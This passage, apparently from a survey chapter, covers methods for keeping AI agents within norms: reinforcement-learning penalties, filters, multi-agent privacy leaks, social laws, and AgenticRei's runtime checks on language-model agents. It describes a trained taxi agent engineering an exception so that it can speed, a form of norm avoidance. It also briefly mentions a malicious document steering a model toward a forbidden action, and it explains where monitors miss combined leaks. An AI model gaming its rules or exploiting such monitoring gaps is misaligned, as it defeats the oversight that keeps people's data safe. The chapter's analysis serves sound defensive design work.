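Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with two million training steps, which took about ten minutes. The strict version of the taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77 points, out of a possible 79 for a compliant taxi. He also tried a tolerant version that could accept one expected violation. It took a short cut across the pavement that the strict taxi avoided, and scored higher. A designer who allows such a margin has to be sure that the permitted violations are minor.

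In one version, waiting without a passenger carried no penalty. The norms allowed the taxi to speed if it was carrying a passenger in the evening, because it was then running late. The taxi learned to delay picking up its passenger until evening so that it could drive fast, a behavior Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. It violated no norms and earned the maximum of 140.5 points.

Neufeld had identified the underlying problem in the training signal, which gives no penalty for breaking a norm that another norm overrides. The lack of a penalty is fair to a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but it gives an agent that can create the exception itself no reason to avoid doing so. If privacy rules were looser in emergencies, a hospital assistant might similarly learn to leave requests unanswered until they became emergencies. The designer could add a small penalty for breaking an overridden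 norm, but it should depend on whether the agent brought about the exception.

### Filtering or training

A filter can guarantee that the agent never takes an action its rules forbid in the current state, as long as a permitted action exists and the labels are right. Alcaraz objects that the agent can still choose a permitted action that makes a worse violation unavoidable later. Sometimes it's better to commit a small violation now to avoid a worse one later, but an agent can't do that if the filter removes every forbidden action.

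A trained agent can learn to accept the smaller violation because its estimates include future penalties, but this depends on how much the designer discounts them. Reinforcement learning usually gives distant rewards less weight than immediate ones. If penalties are discounted the same way, the agent's estimate improves when it postpones an unavoidable violation. Alcaraz therefore recommends not discounting violations in tasks that are certain to end.

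The difference matters most for norms that an agent can meet only over a series of actions. If the assistant has 24 hours to send a report, a filter that checks one action at a time will let it wait until the last minute, when the mail server may be down. An agent trained with a suitable penalty for missing the deadline can learn to send the report early. But the penalty must depend on what has happened so far, since the final state may not show whether the report went out on time.

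Neufeld's original training method has another problem with duties that follow a violation. Suppose the assistant can withhold a diagnosis, disclose it and notify the patient, or disclose it without notifying the patient. The duty to withhold forbids both kinds of disclosure, so both get the same penalty. The assistant therefore has no incentive to notify the patient after a disclosure, although the rules require it.

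In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) address both problems by adapting a technique that attaches a monitor to the learner. They express norms in a logic of finite sequences and train the agent to minimise penalties for violations. Their case studies cover duties that arise when a norm is violated, exceptions, and duties that extend over time.

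Filters are better when the norms change. Neufeld and colleagues chose defeasible deontic logic partly because it makes the rules easy to amend. Alcaraz's taxi can switch a norm on or off when instructed, if it practised with such instructions in training, but it can't follow a norm it never trained with. If a ward decides at noon to ban sending copies to patients' phone apps, a filter can block them a minute later. A trained assistant will keep trying to send them until somebody retrains it. With the filter in place, it may also stall on tasks it used to complete, as the supervised Pac-Man did after training without penalties.

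## Keeping several agents within the rules

A filter that checks one action at a time can pass a series of actions that together break a rule. Wiegel and van den Berg (2009) left this problem unsolved in their design. A JACK plan can include a subtask without specifying how to do it, and JACK picks a plan for the subtask only when the agent reaches that step, so each plan may pass its own check even though the combination breaks a rule. The problem is worse with several agents, because there may be no single agent that sees all the actions.

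### A leak with no forbidden message

Suppose Mrs de Vries attends a hospital class for people with diabetes. The insurer pays for such classes, so it gets an invoice, and it also gets a list of who attended. Three agents handle the paperwork:

| Sender | Recipient | Message | Why the rules allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | billing agent | visit 4471, diabetes class | billing may see treatments |
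| Billing agent | insurer | visit 4471, diabetes class, €60 | the invoice names no patient |
| Scheduling agent | insurer | Mrs de Vries, visit 4471 | the list has no medical content |

The insurer matches the visit numbers and learns that Mrs de Vries has diabetes.

STIT logic shows why it is hard to say who broke the ban on telling the insurer. If the billing and scheduling agents send their messages at the same moment, only the pair sees to it that the insurer knows, because neither message is enough on its own. But if the billing agent sent the invoice yesterday, today's attendance list guarantees the leak, so the scheduling agent alone sees to it, perhaps without knowing that the invoice exists.

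### Trying the plans out first

Wiegel and van den Berg sketch a remedy, which is to do a trial run of the plans and check the result against the first plan's constraints. If the assistant called a "deliver report" subtask and JACK picked a plan that copied in the insurer, the trial run would reveal the copy before anything went out.

The assistant's trial run would probably miss the leak about Mrs de Vries. It ends when the assistant hands the treatment to the billing agent, unless the assistant can also simulate that agent's plans. Even then, the attendance list is not part of the chain of events that follows from the assistant's action, because the scheduling agent sends the list every evening whatever the assistant does.

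A trial run can also differ from the real one, because JACK picks plans according to what the agent believes at the time. Testing every combination of plans soon becomes impractical, since ten subtasks with three possible plans each give 59,049 combinations. The remedy suits a single agent with short chains of plans.

Mermet and Gaële Simon prefer proofs for this reason in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*. Their method gives each agent an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout its behaviour, and splits the proof into small independent parts. In one example, an agent controls the traffic light on a main road. A safety rule forbids the main light from being green while the side road's light is green or orange, and another rule requires the main light to be green at all times. Ranking safety first turns these rules into two invariants. The main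 light must be orange or red whenever the side light is green or orange, and it must be green otherwise.

But the agent can't maintain these invariants unless the agent that controls the side light cooperates. If the side light turns green while the main light is green, the safety invariant fails before the first agent can react.

### Social laws

A social law restricts what each agent may do so that every combination of the remaining actions is acceptable. For the traffic lights, the law could give each road its own half of a two-minute cycle, with a gap between the halves. For the hospital, it could forbid putting visit numbers on attendance lists. The scheduling agent can follow this rule without any information about invoices.

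Such a law leaves the insurer without visit numbers, so it can't check that anyone attended the class it is paying for. The law is useful only if the agents can still do their work under it, so the hospital may have to offer the insurer another check, such as an independent audit.

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of social laws for artificial agents in the 1990s. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) study a closely related idea using alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). An ATL model has a set of states. In each state, every agent picks one of its available actions, and these actions together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A can guarantee φ whatever the others do. If A is empty, the formula means that φ holds whatever any agent does, which is what a social law has to achieve.

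Galimullin and colleagues add operators that grant or remove actions. In their example, two robots must carry an oxygen tank from a salon to Bob's room. The salon, the balcony and Bob's room form a circle, and the tank moves only if both robots go the same way. One robot can only go left, so they have to cross the balcony, where the heat is bad for the tank. The designer grants that robot "right" and removes "left" from the other until the tank reaches Bob. Now the tank can't reach the balcony before it reaches Bob, whatever the robots do.

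This guarantees only that the tank stays out of the heat. If one robot keeps pulling left and the other right, Bob never gets his oxygen. Removing actions can stop agents from doing something forbidden, but it is not enough to make them do what they ought to do.

The definition also requires every agent to keep at least one action in every state. If an update would remove all of an agent's actions in a state, the agent keeps all of them there, including the dangerous ones. As with JACK plans, the hospital would want a safe fallback action, and here no update should be able to remove it.

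Removing actions can also reveal information. In the version of the logic that covers knowledge, Galimullin and colleagues assume that agents know which actions they have. So if a rule removes an action only when some condition holds, the agent learns whether the condition holds. If the hospital blocked attendance lists only for patients with diabetes, the scheduling agent could work out who has diabetes. A ban on visit numbers for all patients avoids this.

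### Preventing violations and responding to them

*Regimentation* means making a violation impossible. The hospital regiments its ban if its mail server blocks every message that would send the insurer a diagnosis. *Enforcement* means leaving violations possible but detecting and responding to them, for example by suspending the agent that sent the message.

Mohajeri Parizi (2024), in *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures*, similarly distinguishes systems that are "compliant by design" from systems that need governance. Building fixed policies into a program is efficient but makes them hard to change. A separate policy server lets administrators change the rules without changing the program. Both methods suit simple access rules but are inadequate when rules conflict or need interpretation, when a duty arises only after an act, or when people or organisations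 in the system may not comply.

The mail server can enforce a prohibition by blocking a forbidden letter, but it can't enforce a duty this way, because there is nothing to block when the assistant fails to write a report to the GP. A monitor has to detect the missed deadline, and another agent or a person has to send the report.

The monitor must also have access to the right events. If it monitors only the billing agent, it will never detect the leak about Mrs de Vries. It could detect the leak by monitoring everything the insurer receives, but it would then hold a collection of private data that itself needs protection.

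A sanction changes a program's behaviour only if the program is designed to take it into account. If an agent maximises its expected reward, gains five points from a forbidden short cut and has a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 100 points to deter it. A points penalty won't deter an agent that ignores rewards, but the hospital can still restrict the agent's access or hold its supplier responsible.

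Agents can also have duties about when to sanction others. Pigozzi and van der Torre rewrite Chisholm's four sentences for two agents. Agent i ought to do something. Agent j ought to sanction i if i doesn't do it, and ought not to sanction i if i does. In fact, i doesn't do it. In a carelessly designed logic, it follows that j both ought and ought not to sanction i. Representing times and settled facts largely removes the problem here too, if the hospital's monitor waits until the deadline has passed.

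Someone must also have the authority to set rules, judge violations and impose sanctions. An institution assigns these powers and can prevent violations by coordinating the agents. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives traffic lights as an example of a *correlated equilibrium*, in which each party gets a signal and does best by following it if the others follow theirs. A hospital could coordinate its insulin orders similarly by sending "order" to one agent and "wait" to the other. If both agents want exactly one order, neither gains by disobeying. Finding some correlated equilibrium is computationally easy for many kinds of game, but finding the one with the highest total benefit is usually hard.

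### Norms in a separate advisor

Mohajeri Parizi proposes *normative advisors*, which keep the norms in a component separate from the acting agent. The advisor stores these norms in eFLINT, the language in the auction example, while the acting agent has its own beliefs, goals and plans.

As with a policy server, the hospital can change the norms without changing its other agents' plan libraries. Each source of norms can also have its own advisor, such as one for hospital policy and one for national law. If the advisors disagree, the assistant can report the conflict. In a single merged rule book, that conflict might already have been resolved in a way that nobody remembers.

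A separate advisor does not by itself make an agent comply. An agent that may ignore its advisor still needs a monitor, and one that must obey it is under regimentation. An advisor also doesn't necessarily have more information than the agent it advises. If the billing and scheduling agents each consult their own advisor, neither advisor receives both messages. A shared advisor could connect the messages if it keeps a record of earlier ones and has a rule about combining them.

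### Duties that depend on other agents

Agents often have duties that start only when another agent has done its part. Pigozzi and van der Torre's proposal, under which an agent may build only on its own expected compliance, needs some care when duties form a chain. Their abstract example has this form at the hospital:

- If a test result arrives, the assistant ought to send it to the GP's practice.
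- If the assistant sends it, the practice software ought to confirm receipt.
- If the assistant sends it and the practice software confirms receipt, the practice software ought to book an appointment.

When the result has arrived but the assistant has not sent it, only the assistant has a duty. Once the assistant sends it, the practice software ought to confirm receipt. Because the software may build on its own confirmation, it also ought to book an appointment.

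Pigozzi and van der Torre get this result by computing each agent's duties separately and then combining them. A cruder method would reject the third rule because its condition mentions another agent's act, and the practice would then never have a duty to book.

Permissions can also depend on other agents, which is easier to overlook. Anonymous invoices are harmless only if nobody sends the insurer a list linking visit numbers to names. A designer who writes such a permission should record what it assumes about the other agents. Otherwise, someone may later add visit numbers to the attendance list without realising that the invoices' anonymity depends on leaving them out.

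### Conflicting reports

The assistant may also get contradictory information from other agents. Suppose the admissions agent reports that a patient consented to disclosure, the records agent reports that she did not, and a third agent reports that the other two have probably confused her with another patient of the same name.

*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes an "adjudicator" agent for cases like this. It receives the reports over time, weighs the arguments behind them, and gives people a recommendation with a justification. It has to withdraw conclusions when better evidence arrives, handle degrees of likelihood, and keep reasoning despite contradictions. Each step of an argument must also follow a stated pattern that a program can check, even if the step is only probable.

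Bringsjord and colleagues compare this with OSCAR, a program by the philosopher John Pollock that gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1. An argument can defeat a statement if every statement the argument relies on is stronger. They object that OSCAR has no checkable patterns for steps that are only probable, so a user can't verify why one argument won.

The adjudicator needs to know where each report came from, because it cannot weigh the arguments just by counting reports. If the admissions agent and two others all copied the same faulty form, there would be three reports that the patient had consented but only one source.

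What the agents will do with the answer also matters. The hospital can't undo a disclosure, but it can usually delay one by an hour, so while the reports conflict, the assistant should withhold the data from the insurer and ask the patient.

### Checking language-model agents from outside

The same problems now arise with agents built on language models, which call software tools and send messages to one another. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a system that checks these calls and messages before they take effect. The language model has no part in the decision. If a malicious document persuades the model to attempt a forbidden action, the check still stops it, as long as the policy covers the action and the software describes it correctly.

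AgenticRei handles each action in three steps:

1. **Extract.** Software intercepts the tool call or message and describes it as a subject, an action and a resource, such as "billing agent, send, invoice". It also discards credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A logic engine compares this description with the policy and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", along with any duties that the permission carries. A missing rule, an error or a timeout leads to default-deny.
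3. **Apply.** The software either lets the action go ahead or returns a message explaining the violation. It passes any duties to the agent, registers their deadlines, and alerts someone if the agent misses one.

The policy language Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and *dispensations*, which release an agent from an obligation. For instance, a policy can permit an agent to install software on a company machine but oblige it to notify the head of information security afterwards. A ranking of rules settles conflicts, so a permission for agents with approval from a named authority can override a ban on exporting data.

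Rei also supports class hierarchies, so a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results once someone declares them a subclass.

A longer example about payments combines these features. An agent may make a high-value payment only with approval from the treasury, and must then file a report within 15 days unless the recipient is exempt. But the sample policy's only permission to make payments requires treasury approval, so under default-deny the agent can't make small payments without approval either. This makes the policy stricter than intended, though a company could fix it by adding a permission for small payments.

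In preliminary measurements on one machine, each complete check took less than 10 milliseconds. The logic engine accounted for less than one millisecond of that, and communication between programs took the rest. The engine does much of the work when the policy loads, by deriving the consequences of the class hierarchy in advance.

AgenticRei is a prototype that simulates credentials by comparing the issuer's name with a list and does not check cryptographic signatures. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting it to the platforms on which companies run agents, and they support their claims with worked examples, not tests on realistic workloads. The system can reliably record that an agent has a duty, but this does not ensure that the agent fulfils it.

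### Would it catch the leak?

Suppose the hospital uses its existing rules as AgenticRei's policy and routes all three messages about Mrs de Vries through it. The engine permits the assistant's message because billing may see treatments, the invoice because it names no patient, and the attendance list because it contains no medical information. The checks take about 30 milliseconds in total, and the insurer then has everything it needs to work out Mrs de Vries's treatment.

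Faster or stricter checking of single messages would not help, because the engine's store contains stable rules and no history of what each agent has sent. The engine therefore evaluates the attendance list without reference to the invoice. Joshi and colleagues explicitly choose to check single actions rather than sequences. They mention other systems that verify an agent's sequence of actions, but checking each agent's sequence separately would also miss this leak, since the billing and scheduling agents each sent the insurer only one message.

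AgenticRei's audit log might help investigators. It records each decision and the version of the policy in force, but it stores only the names of attributes, not their values. An investigator could see that both messages had a visit number but would need other records to confirm that the number was 4471 in both.

The hospital could express its social law in Rei as a ban on attendance lists that contain visit numbers. AgenticRei would then block the list without needing any history. This works for leaks somebody has foreseen, but the next leak may come from the appointment time, the room number or the price.

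Alternatively, the hospital could keep a record of everything the insurer has received and check each new message against it. The rule would forbid any message that, together with the record, links a patient to a treatment. Whichever message came second would be blocked, so the hospital would have to decide which one matters more. All agents would also have to share one record and update it one message at a time. If two checks ran at once, both messages could pass because neither would be in the record yet.

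### What the calculations cost

Researchers measure the difficulty of such reasoning by how its cost grows with the size of the problem. The results vary greatly with the question:

| Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can these SDL formulas all be true together? | PSPACE-complete |
| The same for STIT with one agent | NP-complete |
| The same for STIT with two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
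| The same for STIT with groups and more than three agents | undecidable |
| Does a given ATL model satisfy a formula about granting or removing actions? | P-complete |
| Does a social law exist that achieves a given goal? | NP-complete |
| What follows from these defeasible deontic rules? | grows in proportion to the rule set |

P-complete problems are among the hardest a computer can solve in polynomial time, which usually counts as manageable. For NEXPTIME-complete problems, even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. No program can correctly answer every instance of an undecidable problem.

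The standard PSPACE result for SDL covers formulas with obligations nested inside other obligations. If a rule book has no such nesting, the problem is only NP-complete, because one ideal world is enough to show that a given sentence is not obligatory, so a small model suffices.

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) supplies the results for individual STIT. The undecidability result, which *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) attributes to a proof from 2008, concerns statements about what groups of agents bring about. The hospital needs such statements to describe its leak, and it has more than three agents if the insurer's software is counted. But the 2013 paper also shows how to translate a version of group STIT with a fixed limit on each agent's actions into a logic where every satisfiable formula has a finite model. The limit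 is a minor restriction for the hospital because its software has a finite list of functions.

The two results about social laws come from Galimullin and Louwe Kuijer's 2024 work and its successor. Galimullin and colleagues cite the earlier proof that finding a law is NP-complete, and prove that finding a limited set of changes to the agents' actions is also NP-complete. Checking a law is much easier than finding one, so a designer can propose a law and have a program test it.

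Checking is efficient relative to the size of the model, but the model may be too large to build. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states. If three agents have four actions each, there are 64 joint choices per state, or 65,536 transitions in all. With ten such agents, there are more than a billion transitions.

### Small rule books and worst cases

Stenseke illustrates exponential growth with someone choosing the best combination of ingredients at a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to assess at one per second. Sixty ingredients would take about 37 billion years at that rate. Even at a billion salads per second, they would take about 37 years, though Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion years for this faster rate.

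These numbers assume that a program tries every combination, so a particular small problem may still be quick to solve. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations. A program that tests a million per second can check them all in about a second, and good solvers skip most of them. A hospital with thirty simple rules may never encounter a problem that takes long to solve.

Worst-case solving times matter more if somebody else chooses the problem. An insurer's agent could send requests designed to make the hospital's solver run out of time. Under default-deny, the agent would gain no data that way, but it might delay an urgent request from a paramedic. The hospital should therefore limit how much computing time each outside agent can use.

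Stenseke concludes from a wide range of such results that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is plausible for a machine that must find the best action in any situation, but a hospital assistant often needs only to find an action that breaks no rule. He also suggests using simple moral rules as shortcuts and designing institutions in which good behaviour is easy to compute, and social laws do both.

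He distinguishes exact solutions from approximate ones that stay within a known distance of the best. The difference matters for the hospital's leak. Finding pairs of messages that reveal a diagnosis is easy, because a program only has to match visit numbers. But choosing the fewest messages to withhold so that no such pair gets through is NP-hard in general, since one message may belong to many pairs. The program can instead repeatedly pick a pair that would still leak and withhold both messages. This stops every leak of that kind and never withholds more than twice as many messages as necessary.
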